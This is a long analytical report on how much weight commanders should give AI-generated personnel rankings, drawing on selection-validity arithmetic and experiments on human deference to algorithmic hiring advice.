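Experts' judgments lose validity mainly through inconsistency. An assessor gives the interview a lot of weight for one candidate and very little for the next, usually without noticing. Researchers have shown this by fitting a formula to an expert's past ratings and comparing its predictions with the expert's own. The formula captures only the expert's average habits, yet it typically predicts better than the expert does. The expert's case-by-case departures from those habits must therefore have made the predictions worse overall.

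An override of a ranking is much like an expert's departure from a formula. When researchers isolate the part of an expert's judgement that a formula cannot reproduce, that part usually predicts the outcome weakly or not at all. But the experts in those studies were mostly interpreting the same facts that went into the formula. A commander who has information the ranking lacks, such as news from a hospital about a candidate, is in a better position than those experts to improve the choice.

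### How much say should the commander have?

Suppose the port commander could rate all 250 candidates who pass the screen-out. The software's score has a validity of 0.45 and the commander's rating has a validity of 0.25. The two correlate at 0.30, because good engineers tend to score well on both. These values are hypothetical, though the validities are close to those in the meta-analysis. To combine the scores fairly, an analyst first standardises them by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average.

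If both scores count equally, the validity of the combination is:

(0.45 + 0.25) / √(2 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.70 / 1.61 ≈ 0.43

This is lower than the software's 0.45, so giving the commander an equal say makes the choice slightly worse than ignoring the commander altogether. The weights that predict performance best are:

software: (0.45 − 0.30 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.41

commander: (0.25 − 0.30 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.13

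With these weights, the validity rises to about 0.47. The commander's rating improves the choice as long as it gets less than about three-quarters as much weight as the software's score. Above that, the errors in the rating outweigh the information it adds.

Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity*, show that this can happen in ordinary selection when an employer adds a second valid test and the total score becomes less valid. Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity of selection composites*, attributes the effect to a trade-off between the predictors' validity and their correlation with one another. In the port example, if the correlation between the software and the commander were 0.10 instead of 0.30, equal weighting would give a validity of 0.47, and giving the commander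 an equal say would be justified. If the correlation were 0.56, the best weight for the commander would be zero. A commander who mostly rereads the records the software has already scored is probably closer to the second case.

The best weights also make one standard deviation of the software's score worth about 3.3 standard deviations of the commander's rating. If Ruiz leads Corporal Hale by 0.2 standard deviations on the software's score, the commander should prefer Hale if the commander rates Hale at least 0.65 standard deviations higher, which will happen fairly often. If Ruiz leads by a full standard deviation, the commander would need to rate Hale 3.3 higher, which will almost never happen. Under free override, the commander's opinion decides every case in which the commander overrules the software, however small the difference in the commander's ratings or large the software's lead.

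### The arithmetic changes on a short list

The commander sees only the software's top ten candidates from a pool of 250. Their scores are close together, so the software's ranking is much less useful for telling them apart than it was across the whole pool. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the software's validity falls from 0.45 across the 250 to about 0.18 within the ten. The commander's validity falls less, from 0.25 to about 0.15, because the software didn't use the commander's opinion to select the ten.

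Within the ten, the two are almost equally good. Standardising both scores again among those ten and counting them equally gives a validity of about 0.22, which is better than following the software's order. Giving the commander an equal say therefore improves the choice somewhat when it is limited to the short list, although it would do harm over the whole pool. This supports one suggestion from Kuncel and colleagues, that employers with many applicants let a formula remove all but a final group and have people choose among those left. This approach doesn't help anyone whom a bad requirement removed before the scoring started.

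Under the same assumptions, one place in the ranking makes little difference to expected performance. The top-ranked person of 250 will outperform the tenth about 64% of the time. When two neighbours in the ranking are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the higher-ranked one will do better about 51% of the time. A commander who takes the fourth name instead of the third technically overrides the ranking, but the expected loss in performance is so small that almost any sensible reason would justify it.

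All of that assumes the software always gives the same record the same score. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested this on free trials of two commercial recruitment tools, Talenteria and Manatal. According to its *Technical Annex*, staff created ten identical listings for each of two jobs and sent the same CV to all ten. In *Humanless Resources?*, the group reports that Talenteria scored one legal officer's CV anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and a technologist's CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored eight of ten copies of the technologist's CV at 28%, but it gave an AI-written version 55% on one submission and 78% on another.

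If Talenteria's ten scores for the legal officer scattered in the usual bell shape, a range that wide suggests a standard deviation of a little under 0.6 points. Two applicants whose long-run average scores differ by half a point would then appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Variation like this matters most at a cut-off. In a second round of tests, Privacy International's staff told Talenteria to reject anyone below 6, and two of the ten identical legal officers fell below the line. (The filter then failed to sort either of them.)

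Other results raise doubts about what the scores measured. The AI-written CVs generally scored higher than the human-written ones, even though one AI-written CV still had placeholder text where the degree should have been. On Manatal, adding a language requirement to the legal job raised a candidate's match from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications.

Talenteria replied that it had since changed its AI models and scoring logic, and that recruiters can now replace the AI's match score with their own. Manatal did not reply. The tests used only two people's CVs and trial versions of the products, so they don't show how much a military system's scores would vary. But they expose a weakness in applying the older research to AI. A regression formula gives the same record the same score every time, and this consistency is much of the reason that formulas beat experts. A tool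 that gives one CV both 5.5 and 7.23 has lost part of that advantage. The owner of any staffing system could check its consistency by submitting the same profile ten times.

### What is different about missions

The meta-analysis covers jobs in which employers could compare many people's scores with their later performance. An agency that has repaired twelve ports cannot make that comparison with any confidence. Formulas fitted to few cases predict new cases poorly. Formulas for predicting advancement had an average validity of 0.50 in the groups used to build them, but only an estimated 0.36 in a new group. With a dozen cases, the drop would probably be much larger.

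That doesn't necessarily make the commander a better judge, because the commander has also seen few port repairs. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from published research, or asking several experts to set them and then applying the same weights to every candidate. This keeps the experts' knowledge of the work and removes most of the inconsistency. For rare and complex jobs, they propose that experts make specific predictions that somebody can check later. For example, a commander might give Lieutenant Brandt a 70% chance of having the first link running within ten days. One such prediction proves nothing, but after a few years of checking them, a headquarters would know whose predictions to trust.

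According to the meta-analysis, an old formula can still suit a new task, because the main dimensions of jobs such as management have stayed stable for decades and a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong. The formula would fail badly only if something that used to predict success began to predict failure. This argument is convincing about weights, but at the port the software lacks an input. It has a column for satellite work but none for fibre-optic cable, which the job requires, and reweighting the existing columns won't add one. A commander who spots the problem should correct the requirement and rerun the search.

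Team fit gives the commander a stronger case for an override. The software scores people one at a time, so its top six could all be cable splicers, with nobody who can configure the network switches. Replacing the sixth person with the ninth would lower the average score but produce a team that can finish the work. The commander can make that change without believing that the ninth person is the better engineer. The need for a switch specialist is easy to write as a rule that the software could apply to every possible team, but it is harder to write one for problems like two sergeants who stopped speaking to each other after their last deployment.

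Knowledge from outside the record can be a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that the ranking didn't take into account, or it can be gossip. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether somebody else could verify the fact and whether it would count equally against anyone it applied to. A candidate's old quarrel with the harbour master might pass both tests if the harbour master controls access to the cable ducts and has refused to let the candidate in. It fails the second if the commander merely took the harbour master's side.

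Finally, validity depends on how the employer measures performance, which is often by a supervisor's rating. Random error in the ratings does little to distort the comparison, since it lowers the validity of the formula and of the expert by the same proportion. Systematic error can reverse the result. Suppose supervisors give high ratings for tidy paperwork, and ratings correlate at only 0.50 with success on a mission. If the software's score is related to success only through whatever the ratings measure, its validity for success is 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.23. A commander whose judgement has a validity of 0.25 for success itself would then be slightly better than the software, even though a study based on ratings would show the software far ahead. Few headquarters could tell whether their ratings had this problem, because missions such as repairing a port are done by teams, and the results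 rarely give a clean measure of each person's contribution.

### Three ways to use the commander's judgement

The simplest design is free override, in which the commander sees the ranking and may choose anyone. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested something close to it in *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*. They asked 269 people with hiring experience to predict the job performance of 40 applicants, using each applicant's intelligence score, conscientiousness score and rating from an unstructured interview.

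Participants who combined the three in their heads reached an average validity of 0.16. Those who could adjust a formula's predictions as they liked reached 0.28, and those who set their own weights for a formula reached 0.31. The prescribed formula, with no adjustment, had a validity of 0.36. Free adjustment lowered validity by 0.08 compared with following the formula, but was still much better than having no formula. For an agency whose commanders would otherwise choose by reading files, a ranking they can overrule may be a clear improvement.

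Participants in the experiment saw only the three numbers that went into the formula, so they had no chance to discover a broken leg. The experiment therefore measures what people lose by adjusting the formula's output when they know nothing extra. A commander with outside knowledge should lose less and might gain, though the experiment can't show how much. Records from employers whose managers can hire against a test's recommendation come closer to the commander's situation.

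A second design caps the adjustment. If the port commander can move any score by up to three points, Ruiz's 81 can drop to 78 and Hale's 74.5 can rise to 77.5, and Ruiz still ranks higher. Two candidates four points apart could change places. The cap therefore leaves close calls to the commander and protects large leads, which is roughly consistent with the exchange rate in the worked example. Kuncel and colleagues also suggest limited adjustments that start from the formula's score.

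There is little evidence that limiting how far people can adjust a model's predictions helps. *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies in which 150 and 192 students predicted university applicants' first-year grades from school grades, admission test scores and personal statements. Students could adjust a statistical model's predictions freely in the first study, but only within a limit in the second. In both, the unadjusted model predicted better than the students. The studies don't show whether the limit helped, because neither compared limited with unlimited adjustment, and the second also withheld information about the predictors from half its students.

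In *The autonomy-validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) report that people generally made slightly better predictions when they adjusted the model's predictions or chose consistent weights than when they relied on unaided judgement. Telling participants how valid each predictor was helped a little when they set the weights, but not when they adjusted the model's predictions. People seem to find it easier to use general information about what predicts success when they write a rule than when they look at one applicant.

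The third design enters the commander's rating into the formula. The commander rates each of the ten people before seeing the software's ranking, and the software adds the rating at a fixed weight that is the same for everyone. The best weights in the example were 0.41 for the software score and 0.13 for the commander's rating. Suppose Ruiz has a standardised software score of 2.2 and a commander's rating of 0, which is average, while Hale has a score of 1.9 and a rating of 1.5. Ruiz's total is 0.41 × 2.2, or 0.90. Hale's is 0.41 × 1.9 + 0.13 × 1.5, or 0.97, so the commander's rating moves Hale ahead.

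The prescribed formula in the 2022 experiment worked similarly. One of its three inputs was an interviewer's rating, and the formula had the highest validity of the four methods. But the rating came with the file, so the experiment didn't test what happens when deciders know that their own ratings will enter the formula. A commander who wants a friend on the team could give the friend the maximum rating and everyone else the minimum. Adding a second rater makes this kind of manipulation harder and should also improve accuracy. If two officers' ratings each have a validity of 0.25 and correlate at 0.40, their average has a validity of about 0.30.

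This design also helps anyone studying deference, because it records the commander's rating before the ranking appears. Staffing systems usually lack this first answer. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weight, and with few past missions that choice will itself be a judgement. Commanders may also resent the formula, and it won't improve their choices if they quietly ignore it. In an overview of the Groningen research, *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025) conclude that people use algorithms more when they keep some autonomy, and often decide more accurately than they would by judgement alone.

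A cap or a fixed weight also handles a real broken-leg case badly. If Ruiz is in hospital, a three-point deduction leaves him at 78 and perhaps still first, and even the lowest possible rating might not put him below every healthy candidate. Either design needs a separate veto for decisive facts, with the fact written down and confirmed by a second person. Kuncel and colleagues recommend recording the reason for any departure from the formula so that somebody can follow it up. A clerk can check whether Ruiz was in hospital, even though nobody will learn how he would have done at the port.

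## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice about candidates

The case for giving commanders a say depends on them forming their own view of the candidates rather than taking it from the ranking. Experiments can test this more directly than staffing records can, because researchers control who sees a recommendation and how good it is. The results seem to conflict. Online volunteers followed biased hiring advice whichever way it was biased, while national security professionals barely changed their judgments in response to advice that would have made them more accurate.

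### Biased advice about equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reported on 528 adults in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a job description and five short CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The study covered 16 occupations. Eight, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

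Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two had names and club memberships that suggested they were White, and the other two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. All had men's names. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the work histories and had 40 other people rate them, then kept four of nearly equal quality for each job. The fifth candidate's history came from a different occupation. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him, because they took that choice as a sign of inattention.

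In every retained trial, the participant chose three of the four qualified candidates, so the decision was which one to leave out. Leaving one out at random would produce a White majority half the time.

Participants first chose without advice. In three later trials, shown in random order, they saw simulated AI recommendations. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set a realistic moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three language models and copied the average rate at which the models favoured White candidates, about three-quarters. Other participants saw the same levels of bias in favour of non-White candidates.

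| Recommendations the participant saw | Chance of a White majority, high-paid jobs | Chance of a White majority, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people showed no significant preference for either group. Severely biased advice shifted their choices by between 28 and 43 percentage points. All of those shifts were statistically significant, as were five of the eight comparisons for moderately biased advice.

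The study's best-known finding is that when the AI recommended only the two White candidates for a high-paid job, participants picked both of them 90% of the time. Without advice, they would have picked both 49% of the time, so the advice closed about four-fifths of the gap between 49% and full agreement. For low-paid jobs, it closed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the corresponding gap.

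The four candidates were about equally good, so these participants did not lose quality by following the advice. They deferred strongly, but this was not automation bias, because nothing in the CVs showed the recommended people to be worse. A commander choosing between neighbours on a ranked list is in a similar position, since the expected loss from either choice is tiny. The harm builds up across many choices. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 close calls between an equally good soldier and sailor, and the software always recommends the sailor. If commanders follow it 90% of the time, 90 sailors and 10 soldiers get the work, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

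People with low opinions of the advice were still swayed by it in some cases. Among those who called the recommendations poor, advice favouring only non-White candidates for high-paid jobs still cut the chance of a White majority by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias shifted choices by just 4 points on average when it matched common racial stereotypes about status, but by 49 points when it ran against them, apparently because they had learned to expect the stereotypical bias and resisted it.

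*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes the participants as recruiters, though most of them probably weren't. They were members of the public, and the largest group, 39%, reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed the results, but that analysis was exploratory and can't replace a test on people who screen candidates for a living.

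Another weakness of the experiment is that the published results exclude the 15% of trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, so they describe the more attentive remainder. The researchers also dropped 429 trials because of an error in how often the simulated AI had recommended each group. The trial without advice always came first, which could have confused the effect of advice with the effect of practice, but the neutral trials came in random order and gave similar results. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people followed severe bias about 90% of the time, instead of nearly always, which indicates that they may recognize the bias without being able to cancel it. However, participants who simply liked another CV better would have produced the same result.

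### Officials and the advice they already agree with

In 2023, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on public-sector decisions, conducted in the Netherlands. Participants decided about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction of how the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

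In two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias, which they measured as following a machine more than a person. If 60% of participants had followed the algorithm against the evidence and 60% had followed the expert, they would still have found no automation bias, even though most people had ignored a warning. The warning may also have been hard to miss because participants received it with the prediction. A commander may not learn that a certificate has expired if that information is in a separate file.

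The experiment with 904 participants also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice. The software therefore didn't create the prejudice, but its predictions gave people a respectable reason to act on it.

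Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants may always have been more careful than the public, or may have been careful because they knew researchers were watching.

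Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did not show selective adherence overall. For high-paid jobs, they followed severely biased recommendations just as closely when the bias contradicted racial stereotypes as when it matched them. This may be because the pattern was easy to see, with two White names recommended and two other names passed over. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on biased advice once they noticed the bias. A commander looking at one soldier whom the AI ranked low has no such pattern to notice, so selective adherence may be more likely there than in an experiment that shows the groups side by side.

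Like stereotypes, professional intuition can affect whether people follow AI advice. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. An officer who does this will catch some faulty advice but will also reject good advice when their intuition is wrong. In a staffing office, the same habit could lead staff to agree with the AI often while deferring to it very little.

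Professional experience doesn't reliably have this effect. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who voiced scepticism about AI tended to accept a system's feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. The scepticism people express in a survey seems fairly separate from how sceptical they are when choosing, as it was for Wilson and colleagues' participants.

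### Professionals who ignored good advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that people welcome algorithmic advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that the advice was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The preference for the algorithm held even when 286 participants predicted how someone would judge a potential romantic partner, which is probably the closest of the paper's tasks to assessing a candidate.

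Logg and colleagues then recruited 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Besides guessing the weight, both groups estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union by July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, giving advice less than the roughly 30% weight usual in such experiments.

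The professionals forecast about as accurately as the public when the advice came from people, but less accurately when it came from an algorithm, because they largely ignored the algorithm's advice.

But the finding rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance to cyber sanctions that were imposed on 29 December 2016, so anyone who ignored it was right to do so. The professionals also differed from the public in gender and age as well as occupation, since 67 of the 70 were men and they were seven years older on average. They were forecasting events, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been equally dismissive of a ranking of people they had never met.

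*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), an older paper, seems to contradict the general enthusiasm for algorithms. It showed that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants chose whether to tie their rewards to the algorithm's future predictions or the human's, and those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

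Logg and colleagues reused one of those forecasting tasks, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, without showing anyone how the algorithm had performed. In their study, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Logg and colleagues also point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Together, the findings suggest that people start out willing to rely on the software and give up on it after seeing it make an error.

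Both papers predate chatbots, and their algorithms were averages or simple statistical models. Later experiments have found a smaller difference in how far people follow advice from a machine and advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference, and a recent experiment with future army officers also found none.

### Cadets who were harder to mislead

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. They also told each cadet either that the adviser had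 been extensively tested or that testing was still under way.

The cadets took part in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 and were aged 25 or under with some university education. On the easier aircraft, where a careful look was enough to answer correctly, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, against 9.0% for the comparison group. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

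Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time, a difference the adjustment can't fully remove.

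Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The public did not respond to this information. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, and commanders should give more weight to advice from a system that is honestly described as well tested. In this experiment, however, the researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. A vendor's claim that its ranking tool is "validated" might likewise make a commander more likely to follow its rankings, regardless of the evidence for the claim.

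The paper also reports that cadets showed algorithm aversion (rejecting correct advice) in 44% of trials. That number is probably far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice on easy aircraft, close to the 516 the paper counts. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet was already right, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer when the AI gives the same one hasn't rejected its advice.

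### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the advice the researchers chose to give. Kahn and colleagues gave advice that was wrong about half the time, so people who seldom changed their answers looked prudent. Logg and colleagues gave mostly good advice, so the same reluctance looked stubborn. Neither experiment shows that military or security professionals are good at telling good advice from bad. How much a commander gains from being reluctant to change a decision depends on the quality of the ranking, which the commander usually doesn't know.

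The task also affects how far people follow advice. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four similar strangers to choose from and no strong grounds for preferring any of them, so a recommendation could easily decide their choice. The cadets had a picture and a guide to the correct answer. Advice probably has the most influence when people have little other information, so a commander could follow the ranking for some names on a list and disregard it for others. A commander who recognizes none of the ten names for the port may simply take the top six. If one of the ten is Sergeant Okafor, who repaired a similar network last year, the commander may pick her wherever she ranks.

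The experiments also differed in when people formed an opinion. Cadets and forecasters gave an answer before they saw the advice, and changing it meant admitting a mistake. Wilson and colleagues showed the recommendations alongside the CVs, so participants had no earlier answer to defend. Staffing systems normally do the same, which is a reason to expect commanders to defer more than the cadets did.

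Some of the conflict exists only because the studies measured different things. A weight on advice of 0.45 can't be compared directly with a 90% chance of picking both recommended candidates. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, which tests whether people favour machines but not how much they defer to advice in general. In Logg and colleagues' work, support for the algorithm fell by 22 points when the rival estimate was the participant's own rather than a stranger's. The port commander's situation is closer to that version, because the ranking competes with the commander's own judgement.

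Expertise gives people knowledge that the software may lack, but it also gives them confidence that may not be deserved. The security professionals' confidence did little to help them on these questions, while the cadets could recognize the aircraft. Few commanders could say whether they are more like the professionals or the cadets when they judge an engineer from a file.

Participants in the other experiments rarely saw the AI make mistakes. Wilson and colleagues never told participants whether a recommended candidate turned out well, and the cadets got feedback only in practice, before any advice appeared. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that deference could fall sharply once a commander has watched a recommended person fail. But the commander's evidence would be one-sided. If Lieutenant Brandt ranks second and does badly at the port, everyone sees it, but nobody learns whether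 the candidate the commander preferred would have done worse.

The stakes may explain why judges follow advice less than Wilson and colleagues' volunteers did. *Man and machine* concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In the Dane County bail experiment, the recommendation closed a little under a fifth of the gap between the judge's usual rate of agreement and full agreement, while severely biased hiring advice closed about four-fifths of the corresponding gap for high-paid jobs. Judges decide such cases routinely and in public, and they see things the tool does not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. They are also subject to distractions, such as fatigue, that don't affect a formula.

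This comparison can't isolate the effect of the stakes, because the judges and the volunteers differed in almost every other respect. It also doesn't show that the judges were right to resist. A systematic review that *Man and machine* cites found that six bail tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tools of that quality leave plenty of room for a well-informed person to do better or worse, and there is little evidence about which happens when judges override the tool.

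### What an invented CV cannot test

Wilson and colleagues paid each participant $8.65, and none of them would ever work with the people they chose. The port commander will spend ninety days with the six engineers and may have to explain to a superior why the network is still down. That responsibility might make the commander more independent than an online volunteer, and more likely to read the files closely and phone a previous supervisor. It might equally encourage the commander to follow the ranking for protection, because a commander who takes the top six and fails can point to the software, while one who chose the ninth name over the second has to defend a personal decision. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger.

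Because the candidates were invented, participants also could not discover anything beyond the written record, such as a "broken leg" like Sergeant Ruiz's surgery. The experiments can show how readily people adopt a recommendation when they have only that record, which is a fair approximation for a commander who has never met any of the candidates. A commander who knows half of them would probably defer less than the volunteers did.

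Wilson and colleagues made the four qualified candidates interchangeable so that they could attribute any racial pattern to the AI's advice. As a result, the study can't show what people would do if the AI recommended someone clearly worse. There was an unqualified fifth candidate, but the AI never recommended him. A commander's most serious error would be to accept a highly ranked engineer whose file shows that he can't do the job, and the best evidence here on that kind of error concerns aircraft wings and tails rather than candidates.

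The experiment also didn't test team selection. Participants picked three people for separate interviews, so they had no reason to depart from the advice for the sake of team fit. They used the same tool for only four trials in 25 minutes. A commander who fills posts every month may grow complacent after twenty good recommendations or hostile after one bad one, but the experiment was too short for either to happen. The University of Washington quotes Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, as calling access to real hiring data "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive. Without it, researchers can randomize the advice but can't track the chosen candidates once they start the job.

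## Experiments that change the review procedure

An agency that runs a staffing system decides how accurate a tool to buy, whether commanders may change its scores, when they see the ranking, what explanation comes with each name, and who reads the log afterwards. Researchers have run experiments on each of these choices. Some changes make reviewers rely less on the software without making them more accurate, and in one experiment the reviewers who relied on it less also got more answers wrong.

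### A more accurate tool and a less careful reader

Recruiters may stop paying attention when their software is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by paying 181 freelance recruiters their usual hourly rates to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a known right answer, which is almost never the case in real hiring. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

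Some recruiters worked alone, and the rest got recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The results below leave out 19 people who failed an attention check, and Dell'Acqua adjusted them for recruiters' characteristics.

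| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those working alone, and did at least as well as those with the 85% accurate tool. Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may get better decisions from a less accurate tool because it keeps people alert.

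A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how this could happen. Suppose a commander can always find the right answer by reading a file closely, but would accept up to a 10% risk of error to avoid the effort. If the tool is right 75% of the time, accepting its recommendation carries a 25% risk, so the commander reads the file and is always right. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the risk is only 5%, so the commander accepts the recommendation and is right 95% of the time, which is worse than with the less accurate tool. But the model assumes that close reading works, and recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time.

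The experimental evidence for preferring the weaker tool is also thin. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference approaches statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also measures recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the groups read different descriptions as well as different accuracy figures. One tool was described as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other "well" with "some mistakes". The wording alone might explain why one group took more care.

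Collins's more basic objection is that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. The published rates imply that in every 100 applications they corrected about 8 of the tool's 15 errors but overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the 75% tool would have corrected about 24 of its 25 errors. That is hard to believe of recruiters who got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong on their own, so the 53% figure may not mean what it appears to.

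A mission owner should therefore take the more accurate tool and ask for a frank account of where it goes wrong. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment in which people shortlisted applicants using a dashboard, gives this some support. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' data more. Those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and the warning may not have improved the choices. A warning that adds ten seconds per file would add less than two minutes for the port commander's ten names and about 42 minutes for all 250 ranked candidates. Both experiments involved personnel selection, but neither tested whether a warning improves decisions made with a highly accurate tool.

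### Letting people adjust the score

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to get people to use a tool they know is imperfect. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 points on average.

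In the first study, of 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could move each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. The second study, of 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change. In that study, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions, 71% when they could move them by up to 10 points or up to 5, and 68% when the limit was 2. People seem to want some control but are not very particular about how much. On average, those who could adjust the predictions used only about half of the permitted change.

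Willingness to use the model was separate from the accuracy of the resulting predictions. In a third study, 818 people made two rounds of predictions. In the first round, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned some of them to use the model's predictions unchanged, some to adjust them by up to 10 points and some to adjust them freely. The unchanged predictions were significantly more accurate than the freely adjusted ones and about as accurate as those adjusted within the 10-point limit.

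In the second round, participants chose a method from a short menu. Those who used only their own judgment were off by 24.5 points on average, compared with 20.3 for free adjustment, 17.9 for capped adjustment and 18.2 for the unchanged model. People who chose different methods may have differed in skill, but Dietvorst and colleagues had also randomly varied whether the menu offered capped or free adjustment, and people offered the capped option did better. Neumann and colleagues' student experiments lacked this comparison.

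The adjustments added little or nothing to the model's accuracy. Allowing them helped because it persuaded people to use the model when they would otherwise have ignored it and done much worse. In a further study, permission to adjust also raised the share of people who chose to use another person's predictions, from 21% to 41%.

A small allowance could therefore be worthwhile for an agency whose commanders quietly ignore the ranking. But if commanders are content with an allowance that hardly changes anything, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they have real authority. Even under the three-point cap in the earlier example, the commander could not have put Corporal Hale ahead of Sergeant Ruiz, but would still feel involved and would take the blame if the team failed.

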